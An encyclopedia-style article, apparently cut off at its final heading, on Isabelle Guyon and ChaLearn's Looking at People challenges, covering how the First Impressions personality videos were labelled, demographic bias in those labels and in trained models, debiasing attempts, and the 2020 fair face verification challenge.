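# Isabelle Guyon and the ChaLearn Looking at People challenges on fairness and bias

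## Guyon, ChaLearn and the first impressions challenges

ChaLearn is a non-profit organisation that runs public competitions in machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples. Its computer vision branch, Looking at People, sets tasks in which software interprets images and videos of people. Two of the branch's projects revealed demographic bias. The first is a collection of video clips, released in 2016 and labelled with strangers' impressions of the speaker's personality. The second is a 2020 contest on fair face recognition.

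Isabelle Guyon founded ChaLearn and is its president. She earned her doctorate in Paris, then spent seven years at Bell Laboratories, where she, Bernhard Boser and Vladimir Vapnik invented the support vector machine, a method that sorts data into two classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. She has organised machine learning competitions since 2003, has been a professor at Université Paris-Saclay since 2015, and has worked at Google DeepMind since October 2022.

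In ChaLearn's competitions, which it calls challenges, every team works on the same task with the same data, and the organisers score all the teams by one rule. They typically publish part of the data with the correct answers, so that teams can train their systems, and withhold the answers for the rest. In a talk introducing ChaLearn, Guyon gave several reasons for running challenges: they advance methods, show which techniques work, and let unknown researchers make a name quickly. But systems are scored on how well they reproduce the organisers' answers, so the quality of a challenge is limited by the quality of those answers.

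Sergio Escalera, a professor at the University of Barcelona and vice-president of ChaLearn, leads Looking at People. In the branch's early contests, the right answer was usually a fact, such as which gesture someone had made. In 2015, it became a matter of opinion when teams in a contest on apparent age had to predict how old people looked, whatever their real age. The review *ChaLearn Looking at People* (2017) presents the data for that contest as the first of their kind. A personality contest followed in 2016, and its right answers were also opinions.

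### Who wrote what

Guyon co-authored much but not all of the personality work. She is one of nine authors on *ChaLearn LAP 2016* (Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the data, and one of six on *Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings* (Chen and colleagues, 2016), which described the labelling method. She is the second of twelve authors on *Design of an explainable machine learning challenge for video interviews* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2017), the plan for the 2017 contest. She is also one of seventeen authors on *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality from Videos* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), a long study of the data and that contest.

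Two further studies of bias in the labels are *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019), by Pérez Principi, Palmero and two others, and *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020), by Jacques Junior, Palmero and three others. Escalera co-wrote both studies. Guyon did not co-write either of them or the results paper of the 2020 face recognition challenge. Escalera is the first of eight organisers ChaLearn listed for the accompanying workshop, and Guyon is not on the list.

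### Real and apparent personality

Psychologists usually measure personality with a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. Apparent personality, by contrast, is the personality that strangers attribute to a person. *First Impressions* (Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Guyon co-wrote, expresses the difference in two formulas. Behaviour depends on the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), while apparent personality also depends on the observer, A = f(P, S, O). The survey criticises researchers for paying almost no attention to the observer. They averaged the impressions of many observers and treated the average as a property of the person observed.

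Perception bias enters through that third variable. It is a systematic effect of someone's perceived gender, ethnicity, age or looks on how others judge them. Several of these are protected attributes, which should not affect how well or how favourably a system treats someone. A program that learns from biased impressions can be unfair because it predicts them accurately.

The organisers used the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality traits, to describe personality. It scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The organisers reversed the neuroticism scale because it is the only one on which a high score is unfavourable.

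### Making the First Impressions data

Ponce-López and colleagues considered interviewing people and giving them personality tests. They decided against it, partly because they thought the test results were biased and variable, and partly because interviews could not produce a large dataset. Instead they used question-and-answer videos from YouTube, which had plenty of footage of people talking to a camera. They downloaded 13,951 videos and kept the 8,581 that were suitable. Software then extracted 32,139 candidate clips from these, each 15 seconds long with exactly one face visible. A second round of manual filtering left 10,000 clips from 3,060 videos, with at most three videos per channel and six clips per video.

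The people in the clips are not representative of the general population. "Makeup", "beauty" and "fashion" are among the twenty most common keywords of the source videos. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues later counted 55% of the people in the clips as women, and found that 86% look Caucasian, 11% African-American and 3% Asian.

The labels came from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The instructions asked each worker to imagine being a human resources specialist at a fast-growing company, judging the personality of candidates who had already passed a competence check. Each worker saw two clips side by side. For each trait, the worker chose the person on the left, the person on the right, or "don't know", and at the end said which of the two they would rather invite to a job interview. The instructions named the five traits and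 matched each with a pair of everyday adjectives, but the answer form showed only the adjectives.

| Trait | What it contrasts, according to the 2018 survey | The workers' adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Imagination and curiosity; shallowness | Imaginative or practical |
| Conscientiousness | Thoroughness and reliability; carelessness | Organized or sloppy |
| Extraversion | Talkativeness and assertiveness; silence and reserve | Friendly or reserved |
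| Agreeableness | Kindness and warmth; hostility and selfishness | Authentic or self-interested |
| Neuroticism, reversed | Emotional stability; anxiety and moodiness | Comfortable or uneasy |

Some of these words fit their traits only loosely. "Friendly" is at least as close to the kindness and warmth of agreeableness as to the talkativeness of extraversion, and many practical people are imaginative. A high extraversion score in these data means only that workers tended to choose the person in that clip as the one who looked friendlier, while psychologists mean considerably more by extraversion.

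Asking workers for a mark out of ten would have been simpler, but they were asked for comparisons instead, mainly because people mark differently, so that one worker's six may be another's eight. With many marks from each worker, it is possible to estimate who is harsh and correct for it, but Chen and colleagues point out that this becomes very hard when a crowd of workers gives only a few labels each. Comparisons avoid the problem because harsh and generous workers alike have to pick somebody. Jacques Junior and colleagues add that comparisons bring out slight differences, make a judgement depend less on the clip the worker saw just before, and spare people the unnatural job of inventing an absolute scale for friendliness.

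None of this removes a preference that most workers share. If they tend to find one group friendlier than another, that group wins more of its comparisons, however harsh or generous individual workers are.

Comparing every pair of the 10,000 clips would have required almost 50 million comparisons, since N clips make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Chen and colleagues ran simulations to find out how few would be enough, and the organisers' budget covered 321,684, about one in 155 of the possible pairs, or some 64 comparisons for each clip. (Jacques Junior and colleagues later put the total at around 345,000 and gave 321,684 as the number with a definite answer on extraversion.) The organisers chose the pairs with a "small-world" algorithm, which links all the clips into one network with short paths between them, so that two clips that were never compared directly can be ranked through a few intermediaries.

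To turn the choices into scores, they fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model separately for each trait. The model gives every clip i a hidden score sᵢ and assumes that a worker prefers clip j to clip i with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

Two clips with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the workers' actual choices most probable. The organisers then rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1.

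Only one worker saw each pair, so the original labels cannot show whether two people would have agreed. Escalante and colleagues therefore showed 100 of the pairs to 12 new participants and measured how far their answers scattered, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even spread). Agreement was highest for conscientiousness, at 0.72, and lowest for openness, at 0.85. Agreement on every trait was better than chance, which suggests that the labels reflect a shared impression, but the high scores show that people also disagreed a lot. The check was small, with 12 people compared with the original 2,500.

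### The two rounds of 2016

The first challenge ran from May to July 2016, ahead of that year's European Conference on Computer Vision. Teams had to predict the five trait scores. They received 6,000 labelled clips for training and 2,000 unlabelled ones to practise on, and the organisers kept the last 2,000 for the final test. Eighty-four people took part, and nine teams reached the final phase.

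The winning team, NJU-LAMDA, ran one neural network on still frames and another on the sound, then averaged the two. They scored 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The runners-up were within the margin of error. Agreeableness was consistently the hardest trait to predict. Ponce-López and colleagues also noticed that the systems gave too few very high or very low scores and distinguished too little between traits, with correlations between traits 25 to 35% stronger in the predictions than in the workers' labels.

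A second round, for the International Conference on Pattern Recognition, followed that summer with the same data. It was a "coopetition", in which teams competed but also earned credit for sharing code that others used. A team under the name BU-NKU came first with 0.913, as the forum account vponcel (2016) announced in *Final Ranking Leaderboard & Paper Writing*. The leap from 0.40 to 0.913 is almost entirely a change of scale. The leaderboards used a simpler formula,

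A = 1 − (1/N) Σ |tᵢ − pᵢ|,

where tᵢ is the workers' score for clip i, pᵢ the predicted score and N the number of clips. It is one minus the average error, and because most clips have scores near the middle, almost any sensible guess does well on it.

### The 2017 job-candidate challenge

Neither 2016 round used the workers' answers to the last question, about the job interview. The 2017 challenge, for the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, was built around those answers. ChaLearn's *2017 Looking at People CVPR/IJCNN Coopetition* page describes it as part of a project to help recruiters and applicants with automatic recommendations, a use that remains disputed. In the first stage, teams predicted how strongly the workers had favoured inviting each person. In the second, they had to explain each recommendation in words a reader could follow. The hope stated in the 2017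 design paper was that explanations would show which visual cues mattered and might expose undesirable biases.

Seventy-two participants registered, and four made valid submissions to the first stage. BU-NKU won again, with a score of 0.9209. The organisers' own baseline, a neural network that combined picture, sound and transcript, scored 0.9162, and none of the other three teams beat it.

These scores make all the systems look more accurate than they were. In *Explaining First Impressions*, the preprint of the seventeen-author study, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018) report that always guessing the average, without looking at any video, scores 0.8817, higher than the fourth-placed team's score. The papers print the formula for the stricter scale, but a constant guess would score near 0 on that scale, so the published scores must be one minus the average error. On that reading, the average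 error was 0.079 for the winner, BU-NKU, 0.084 for the baseline and 0.118 for the constant guess. BU-NKU's error was thus about a third lower than the constant guess's, and the baseline's was 29% lower. When the researchers asked only whether a person scored above or below the average, a version of the winning system was right 77% of the time, against roughly 50% for guessing.

Even that third should be discounted somewhat, because the organisers split the data by clip rather than by person, and 84% of the test clips had at least one companion from the same video in the training set. Escalante and colleagues reply that pose, camera and behaviour can change a lot between two moments of one video, but a system could still gain something by recognising the speaker's face or the room. Inconsistent labels also limited how well any system could do. In one video, the speaker's interview score was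 0.67 in one clip and 0.46 in another.

Only two teams finished the second stage, and they tied for first place. A jury of experts in psychology, recruitment and computing marked their explanations from 0 to 5 on clarity, soundness and three other criteria. TUD, a team from Delft, chose features that are easy to put into words, such as facial movements and the number of words spoken, and fed them to simple linear models. Its predictions were much weaker, at 0.8877, but the jury found its explanations more creative. The other team, BU-NKU, did better on clarity. It reduced each of the five predicted traits to high or low and passed the results through a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in "invite" or "do not invite". It then turned the path through the tree into a sentence, such as one explaining that a woman was not invited because of her low apparent agreeableness and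 extraversion.

Explaining an invitation by the traits reveals little, because it is close to explaining one overall impression by another. The workers had judged the traits and the invitation on the same screen, about the same two people, and the trait scores account for 91% of the variation in the interview scores. BU-NKU's sentences contained little about where the trait impressions had come from beyond "facial features" or the voice. Researchers could find out whether a person's gender or skin colour had played a part only by going back to the labels, which proved to be biased.

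## Bias in judgements of personality from video

The workers who labelled the First Impressions clips recorded which of two people they preferred, but not either person's gender, ethnicity or age. Researchers looking for bias had to add that information afterwards. Heysem Kaya and Albert Ali Salah supplied labels for gender and ethnicity based on the speakers' appearance. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues compared these labels with the scores in a 2020 study.

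### Who scores higher

The table gives the correlation between belonging to a group and each score. Zero means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| | Female | Asian | Caucasian | African-American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.169 | 0.010 | 0.083 | −0.100 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.081 | 0.018 | 0.056 | −0.074 |
| Extraversion | 0.207 | 0.039 | 0.039 | −0.068 |
| Agreeableness | −0.023 | −0.002 | 0.061 | −0.068 |
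| Neuroticism, reversed | 0.054 | −0.002 | 0.047 | −0.053 |
| Job interview | 0.069 | 0.015 | 0.052 | −0.068 |

These are small effects. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so gender accounts for about 4% of the variation in extraversion, and being African-American for 1% of the variation in openness. But the direction hardly changes. African-American people score lower on every measure, and women score higher on everything except agreeableness. (The six rows are not six independent findings, since each worker answered all the questions about a pair on one screen.)

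Small correlations can still produce visible gaps in who gets picked. Escalante and colleagues counted a person as invited if their interview score was above the overall average. By that rule, 56.0% of women and 49.5% of men were invited, which makes the men's rate 88% of the women's. The rate was 56.2% for Asian people, 53.9% for Caucasian people and 44.4% for African-American people. The rate for African-American people was thus 82% of the rate for Caucasian people and 79% of the rate for Asian people.

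The published significance levels overstate the evidence because they treat the 10,000 clips as independent, when they come from only 3,060 videos. If each video counts once, the gap between women and men and the gap between Caucasian and African-American people are each still about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The small lead of Asian people over Caucasian people is less than half a standard error and may well be due to chance. Gender also complicates that comparison, since Pérez Principi and colleagues found that around 70% of the Asian clips show women, who score higher in general. Around 70% of the African-American clips also show women, so that group's low rate arose despite its gender mix.

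Between ages 19 and 60, men's invitation rate rose steadily with age, while women's was highest at 19 to 24 and then fell. Escalante and colleagues conclude that workers preferred younger women and older men, and they cite the correlation between age group and interview score as confirmation. The correlation for men, 0.126, is consistent with this, but the correlation for women is also positive, at 0.074, when a preference for younger women should make it negative. Low scores for teenage girls may explain part of this discrepancy, but people under 19 or over 60 make up only 3.5% of the data. These figures support the preference for older men much better than the preference for younger women.

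### The workers' original choices

These findings all rest on scores that a statistical model computed from the workers' choices. Jacques Junior and colleagues analysed the choices themselves, which ChaLearn has since published. In pairs of one man and one woman, workers chose the woman as friendlier (used to measure extraversion) 55.3% of the time and as more imaginative 53.6% of the time. They chose her for the interview 51.8% of the time. For agreeableness, they chose the woman 49.7% of the time.

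When workers compared an African-American person with a Caucasian person, they chose the African-American person for the interview 47.0% of the time. The split was 48.8% to 51.2% between two men and 45.6% to 54.4% between two women, a gap more than three times as wide. Workers generally favored women over men, but they chose African-American women over Caucasian men only 47.5% of the time. The average scores that Pérez Principi and colleagues calculated show a similar pattern. On openness, African-American women averaged 0.52 and Caucasian women 0.60, while African-American men averaged 0.52 and Caucasian men 0.54.

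When workers compared Asian and Caucasian people, gender affected their choices more than ethnicity did. They chose a Caucasian woman over an Asian man for the interview 53.3% of the time, and an Asian woman over a Caucasian man 52.7% of the time.

To study the effects of looks and age, Jacques Junior and colleagues used software to estimate how attractive and how old each person appeared. They kept only pairs of Caucasian people of the same gender, so that ethnicity and gender couldn't explain the results. The wider the gap in attractiveness, the more often workers chose the more attractive person, especially between two women. Workers tended to prefer the older of two men, except on openness and extraversion, and usually preferred the younger of two women on every measure. This is better evidence for the preference for younger women than the correlation above, though it covers only Caucasian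 people and depends on rough estimates. The age software was wrong by seven years on average when tested on other photographs. The attractiveness software was trained on ratings from 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, so its estimates reflect what people of about that age find attractive.

### How conversion enlarges the gap

Jacques Junior and colleagues also report that converting workers' choices into scores magnified the bias. The conversion uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the difference between two clips' hidden scores determines the chance that a worker prefers one to the other. For example, if a woman's clip scores 0.2 higher than a man's, a worker has a 55% chance of choosing hers. If 55 of 100 workers choose her clip, the difference estimated from their choices is also 0.2.

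To measure bias in the scores, Jacques Junior and colleagues took the same pairs that the workers had judged and counted how often each side had the higher score. In the example, the woman has the higher score every time, so a 55–45 split among the workers becomes 100–0 in the count. The model removed only the noise in individual choices, which had led workers to choose the man 45 times, and did not increase her lead.

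Real groups overlap, so the effect is less extreme, but its size can be estimated. The middle columns of the next table come from Jacques Junior and colleagues' figures, leaving out pairs with tied scores. The last column shows what to expect if conversion only removes noise and the hidden scores within each gender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, the workers' choices determine women's average lead, which in turn determines how often a random woman outscores a random man.

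| Women's share in mixed pairs | Workers' choices | Higher score | Expected from removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 53.6% | 60.8% | 59.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 52.1% | 55.4% | 55.3% |
| Extraversion | 55.3% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Agreeableness | 49.7% | 49.5% | 49.2% |
| Neuroticism, reversed | 51.4% | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| Job interview | 51.8% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

The match is close everywhere except on openness, but it is not proof, because the spread of 0.5 was chosen to fit and nobody has measured it. In the one outside check, that spread implies that the scores should reproduce about 63% of the workers' choices, but Escalante and colleagues put the actual figure above 65%. The true spread is therefore probably a little wider, which would make the expected shares somewhat smaller. Removing noise probably explains most of the magnification, but perhaps not all.

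Noise cannot explain all the results for the smaller groups. In 428 pairs of an Asian man and an African-American woman, workers chose the man as more imaginative 56.5% of the time, but the two sides were level in the scores. Removing noise should have widened the men's lead. The lead probably disappeared because each clip's score depends on all of its comparisons, most of which were with Caucasian people. The scores for such a pair are therefore a poor guide to how workers judged those two people against each other.

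The enlarged gap still matters to anyone who ranks people by these scores, because the ranking can be more biased than any individual worker was. A recruiter who always took the person with the higher extraversion score would choose the woman in nearly 63% of mixed pairs, although the workers chose the woman in only 55%.

### What the labels cannot settle

Pérez Principi and colleagues write that the gender gap in the labels could reflect a difference between the people filmed or a bias in the workers. The people in the clips chose what to film and how to present themselves, and the women may on average have been livelier on camera than the men. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a measure of the speakers' actual personalities, which the data set lacks. The attractiveness results are harder to explain without bias, but attractive people might also be more confident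 or better lit.

*AVI-Personality* (2026), a newer collection of video interviews, includes the comparison missing here, between speakers' self-reported personality and observers' ratings. Links with demographic characteristics varied with the source of the rating and were more frequent in observers' ratings of answers to generic questions, particularly for gender and education. This is consistent with perception bias, though self-reports are not a perfect standard either.

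The choices also don't show how many workers were biased. Women would win 55% of mixed pairs if every worker slightly favoured them, or if one worker in ten always chose the woman and the rest were neutral. Neither analysis distinguishes these cases, because each pair had only one judge and there is no information about the judges' own gender, ethnicity or age.

### How the bias reaches the models

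Systems trained to match these labels score better if they reproduce whatever influenced the workers. Escalante and colleagues checked this for BU-NKU, the winning system of the 2017 job-candidate challenge. Its predictions for men followed the same age pattern as the labels, with almost the same figures above the age of 25. Its predictions for women showed a similar rise and fall, but peaked at 25 to 32. The predictions differed most from the labels for teenagers and people over 60, who were rare in the training data.

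Part of this bias may come from systems memorising individual speakers. Most test clips come from the same videos as training clips, so a system that recognised a speaker could repeat that person's score without having learned anything about age. *Unsupervised Multimodal Learning* proposes a new division of the data to remove this overlap, which would let researchers test whether the bias carries over to speakers who weren't in the training data.

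These systems rely heavily on appearance. When Escalante and colleagues gave a model only the speaker's face and surroundings from the first frame, it correctly predicted whether an interview score was above or below average 71% of the time, compared with 77% for the best system with full video and sound. The speakers' words were of little use. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, report that their model scored 0.9135 using only the picture and 0.8792 using only the words, which is slightly below the 0.8813 from guessing the average for every clip.

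Pérez Principi and colleagues deliberately used the bias. They gave a network estimates of each speaker's facial expression, attractiveness, age, gender and ethnicity to see whether these improved its predictions. Expression helped most, followed by attractiveness and age. Gender helped a little, and ethnicity made the predictions slightly worse on average, perhaps because the network could already detect it from the picture. In a contest scored on agreement with the workers, a team that gave its system estimates of attractiveness would have had an advantage.

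An independent test found that models can also make the bias worse. In *Highly Accurate, But Still Discriminatory*, Köchling, Riazy and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the systems of BU-NKU and the third-placed team, ROCHCI, though they could not guarantee exact copies. They applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The rate for men met this threshold in the workers' labels but fell below it several times in the models' predictions. The rate for African-American people fell below it in BU-NKU's predictions.

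Noise removal is a plausible explanation here too. Köchling and colleagues found that the predicted interview scores varied less than the workers' scores. If a model preserves the average difference between two groups but predicts less variation within each, the groups overlap less, and a cut-off near the middle separates them more sharply. *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) similarly reports that a different video-interview system often amplified gender differences in favour of women.

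Another of Köchling and colleagues' findings does not fit this explanation. The labels slightly favoured Asian people over Caucasian people, but both models favoured Caucasian people. They attribute this to under-representation, which makes errors hard to foresee. They acknowledge that it could be a sampling accident, which is quite possible with only about 60 Asian clips in the test set. The question has some practical importance because one of the 29 recruitment-software companies they surveyed had used the First Impressions data to pre-train its system.

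### Attempts to remove the bias

Shen Yan, Di Huang and Mohammad Soleymani made an early attempt to address bias in 2020. According to a summary by Jacques Junior and colleagues, they found that picture, sound and text each carried a different pattern of bias, and that combining them introduced more bias. They tried two remedies, balancing the training data between groups and adversarial learning. In adversarial learning, a second network is trained to predict a person's group from the first network's internal representation, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Both remedies used the converted scores rather than the original choices.

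Zhu and colleagues took a causal approach. An ordinary model's prediction can be written as

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, c) P(c | X),

where X is the clip, Y the personality score and c the speaker's demographic group. The last term lets the model use the clip to infer the group, and the group to predict the score. Their method aims to replace it with P(c), the group's share of the whole population, so that every clip has the same mix of groups behind it. To approximate this, the network stores an average representation of each combination of race, gender and age, and adds a blend of these averages to each clip's features. But it sets the blend by comparing the clip with each average, so the weights still depend on who is in the clip. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the influence of the group is gone.

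The results support this. Zhu and colleagues compared their model with nine others on the gap between groups in predicted scores, where 0 means no gap.

| Gap between groups | Zhu and colleagues' model | Range of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.058 | 0.062–0.129 |
| Race | 0.175 | 0.183–0.308 |
| Age | 0.352 | 0.394–0.728 |

Their model has the smallest gap in every row, but it improves on the best rival by only about 8% overall. The absolute figures are also hard to interpret. The paper's formula defines them as differences between average predicted scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the workers' labels the averages for ethnic groups of the same gender never differ by more than 0.08. The published gaps, 0.175 to 0.308, are so much larger that they probably measure something else, such as differences in the share of people above a cut-off. Readers can use them to rank the ten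 models but not to judge how much bias is left.

The paper's other fairness measure has a deeper problem, because it depends on the workers' judgement being correct. It compares groups only among people whom the workers scored highly. If workers unfairly gave a capable African-American woman a low score, she is left out of the comparison, and the measure does not penalise a model that repeats their mistake.

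Accuracy has the same flaw. If the labels are biased, a model that stops reproducing the bias should agree with them less, yet Zhu and colleagues' model improved on both measures, with accuracy rising from the previous best of 0.9199 to 0.9211. In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, a study of automated video interviews, Booth, Hickman and Subburaj (2021) did lose some accuracy when they brought gender bias close to zero by removing the features that differed between men and women. Their method achieved fairness with speech and tone of voice, but not with the visual data. Similarly, a survey summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that systems trained on video put protected groups at the greatest disadvantage.

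## The 2020 challenge on fair face recognition

ChaLearn's 2020 challenge was on face verification, the task of deciding whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of its camera with its owner's. Unlike the personality contests, which relied on opinions, this task has a correct answer.

A verification system scores each pair of images for similarity and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. A pair is positive if both images show the same person and negative if they show different people. Accepting a negative pair is a false positive, which might unlock a phone for a stranger. Rejecting a positive pair is a false negative, which locks the owner out. A higher threshold prevents some false positives but causes more false negatives.

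The organisers compared systems using AUC-ROC (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive pair scores higher than a random negative pair. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. At 0.999, the negative pair scores higher in one in 1,000 comparisons.

### The data and AnyVision's part

*FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020) describes a data set of 152,917 images of 6,139 people. Most of the images came from the existing IJB-C collection, and the organisers added 12,549 new ones from the public domain. They deliberately left the data unbalanced, with considerably more light-skinned men than dark-skinned women, because real training data often have the same flaw and they wanted teams to deal with it.

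Annotators labelled two protected attributes, gender and skin colour. For skin colour they used the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which the organisers merged into "light" and "dark". The data also include five attributes that the organisers called legitimate: age group (0–34, 35–64 or 65 and over), glasses, head pose, the size of the face in the image, and whether the image was a photograph or a video frame. Six annotators judged each person's age and skin colour. The organisers knew some people's true ages, so they could correct for annotators who tended to guess too high or too low.

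The organisers also divided the data by person, so nobody in the test images appeared in the training images. They had not done this with the personality clips. The test used 1,228 people, whose images made about 500,000 positive and 500,000 negative pairs.

AnyVision, a company that sells face recognition software, was heavily involved in the challenge. Its staff labelled the images, and it sponsored prizes of €1,000 for the winner and €500 each for the next two teams. Four of the eight people on ChaLearn's *Organizers* page worked for AnyVision. Three of them, Sixta, Robertson and Vazquez, also co-wrote the results paper, which gives university addresses for Sixta and Robertson. The company therefore helped define fairness for a kind of product it sells. There is no sign in the results that this influenced them, but it is a reason to look closely at the definition.

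### How the organisers measured fairness

The definition starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. One arrow runs directly from gender and skin colour to the system's output. Others reach the output through attributes such as glasses, which some groups may wear more often and which make faces harder to recognise.

The organisers had to decide which of these indirect routes count as unfair. They excused glasses because people can easily take them off. ChaLearn's *Challenge description* contrasts this with a system that uses a more accurate model in some neighbourhoods than in others. Because where people live can stand in for their skin colour, neighbourhood would be a "proxy" attribute, and its effect would count as discrimination. In the challenge itself, the organisers treated all five extra attributes as legitimate rather than as proxies.

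Under this definition, a system is fair if its output Ŷ has the same distribution for any two protected groups a and a′ once the legitimate attributes have the same values x:

P(Ŷ | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ | A = a′, X = x).

The probabilities refer to an altered diagram, with the arrows into the legitimate attributes removed. This diagram represents a world in which someone has set those attributes by hand, so gender and skin colour no longer affect who wears glasses. Because there are no proxies to consider, applying the causal theory simply means comparing cases with the same legitimate attributes.

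To turn this into a score, the organisers divided people into four groups: light-skinned men, dark-skinned men, light-skinned women and dark-skinned women. They sorted the image pairs by the combination of legitimate attributes in each pair, for example two frontal photographs of people under 35 without glasses. The five attributes give 48 kinds of image, which can be combined in twos in 1,176 ways. The negative test pairs covered 1,162 of these combinations.

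Within each combination, they calculated an AUC for each group's positive pairs, using all the negative pairs in the test for comparison. They then did the reverse for each group's negative pairs. A group's gap is the distance between its AUC and that of the best group in the same combination:

d(a; x) = max AUC(a′; x) − AUC(a; x).

The final score, Bias, is the largest of the four groups' average gaps over all the combinations minus the smallest. For the runner-up, ustc-nelslip, the average gaps on negative pairs ranged from 0.555 in 10,000 for light-skinned men to 2.306 in 10,000 for dark-skinned women, so its Bias was 1.751 in 10,000.

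### The ranking and the winners

The organisers ranked the teams on three scores: Bias on positive pairs, Bias on negative pairs, and overall AUC. They then averaged the three ranks, so bias counted twice as much as accuracy. The winner, paranoidai, came second on one Bias score and first on the other two scores, so its average rank was (2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.33.

This rule rewards systems that are equally inaccurate for every group. A program that gives every pair the same score has an AUC of 0.5 for each group and no bias. Even if it came last for accuracy, its average rank would have been about 13, enough for roughly twelfth place. Every team therefore had to be more accurate than the organisers' baseline system, which had an AUC of 0.859 in the final test.

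The challenge attracted 151 participants, and 36 teams took part in the final phase. All of the top ten exceeded an AUC of 0.999, as did two teams ranked lower. The three prize-winners took different approaches:

- paranoidai changed the training so that its network spent less effort on pairs of people who obviously look different. It added a second model for hard cases and used that model's answer only when it was extremely confident.
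- ustc-nelslip balanced its training data by dropping some images from the larger groups and adding outside data, then combined the scores of eight models.
- CdtQin estimated how similarity scores were distributed within each group and penalised its network when the distributions differed.

### Which faces the systems confused

Sixta and colleagues averaged the gaps over the top ten teams. The table shows these averages in units of one in 10,000, and how often each of the four groups had the largest gap.

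| | Positive pairs: average gap | Positive pairs: largest gap | Negative pairs: average gap | Negative pairs: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned men | 4.690 | 42.2% | 0.475 | 12.6% |
| Dark-skinned men | 4.748 | 24.6% | 0.775 | 21.4% |
| Light-skinned women | 3.896 | 22.0% | 0.982 | 20.5% |
| Dark-skinned women | 2.349 | 11.2% | 1.783 | 45.5% |

Dark-skinned women have the smallest average gap on positive pairs and the largest on negative pairs. The systems tended to give pairs of images of dark-skinned women high similarity scores whether or not both showed the same woman. At a shared threshold, this makes the systems more likely to mistake two dark-skinned women for the same person (a false positive) and less likely to miss a true match (a false negative). Light-skinned men show nearly the reverse pattern.

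These averages may represent fewer than ten distinct systems, because six of the teams had almost identical results on all three scores. The results of the winner, paranoidai, also differed from those of the other teams. Its largest gap was least often for dark-skinned women, on both kinds of pair, yet their average gap on negative pairs was about four times that of any other group. A few difficult combinations must account for most of that average, and pairs in which both people wore glasses were among the worst.

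Glasses had a similar effect for all ten teams. On negative pairs, the gap for dark-skinned women averaged 1.6 in 10,000 when neither person wore glasses and 2.8 when both did. Sixta and colleagues find this unsurprising, since glasses cover a part of the face that matters for recognition and make people look more alike.

The effect of age is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract links youth to more false positives, but the conclusion links it to more false negatives. The appendix supports the conclusion. On positive pairs, the largest gap between groups averaged 13.4 in 10,000 when both images showed someone under 35, compared with 2.5 for ages 35 to 64 and 3.9 for 65 and over. On negative pairs, the oldest people had the largest gap. These figures are differences between groups, not error rates, but a group that trails the best one by 13.4 in 10,000 must have an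 error rate at least that high. Age and glasses are also hard to separate because older people in the data wore glasses more often.

### Two swapped columns

The paper's leaderboard and appendix also give different Bias figures for each team. The figures match only if the leaderboard's two Bias columns are swapped, as this table shows (again in units of one in 10,000).

| | Leaderboard, "positive" | Appendix, negative | Leaderboard, "negative" | Appendix, positive |
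|---|---|---|---|---|
| paranoidai | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| ustc-nelslip | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| CdtQin | 0.36 | 0.37 | 4.05 | 4.24 |

ChaLearn had warned participants on 25 May that the competition website swapped the labels of the two columns and that it could not correct them. The paper evidently repeats the mistake. The swap doesn't affect the ranking, because both columns count equally, but readers who rely on the printed labels will be wrong about which kind of error each system distributed unevenly.

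Even after the swap, the figures for positive pairs match only roughly, probably because the organisers removed two faulty images before the later analysis, which eliminated 56 of the 500,176 positive pairs. The resulting changes are very small in absolute terms, as Sixta and colleagues say, but the winner's Bias on positive pairs nearly tripled, so differences of this size depend heavily on a handful of images. The paper gives no margins of error. Conti and Clémençon, who study the statistics of face recognition, argue that researchers need them before drawing any conclusion about fairness from this kind of analysis.

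### What the press made of it

The technology site VentureBeat reported that even the best algorithms "still struggle to recognize Black faces", particularly women's. The systems were actually better at matching two images of a dark-skinned woman than two images of anyone else, but they had difficulty telling different women apart. VentureBeat also reported that dark-skinned women were discriminated against "45.5% of the time". That figure is the share of combinations in which their gap was the largest of the four, however small. On average, their gap exceeded that of light-skinned men by 1.3 in 10,000.

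The article also wrongly described false negatives, which are failures to match, as correct matches, and the group aged 0 to 34 as "young children".

An announcement from Escalera's institute, the Computer Vision Center, exaggerated in the opposite direction. *New advances in the detection of bias in face recognition algorithms* credits the top systems with more than "99.9% of accuracy", but an AUC of 0.999 measures how well a system ranks pairs, not how often it makes the right decision.

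### Weaknesses of the measure

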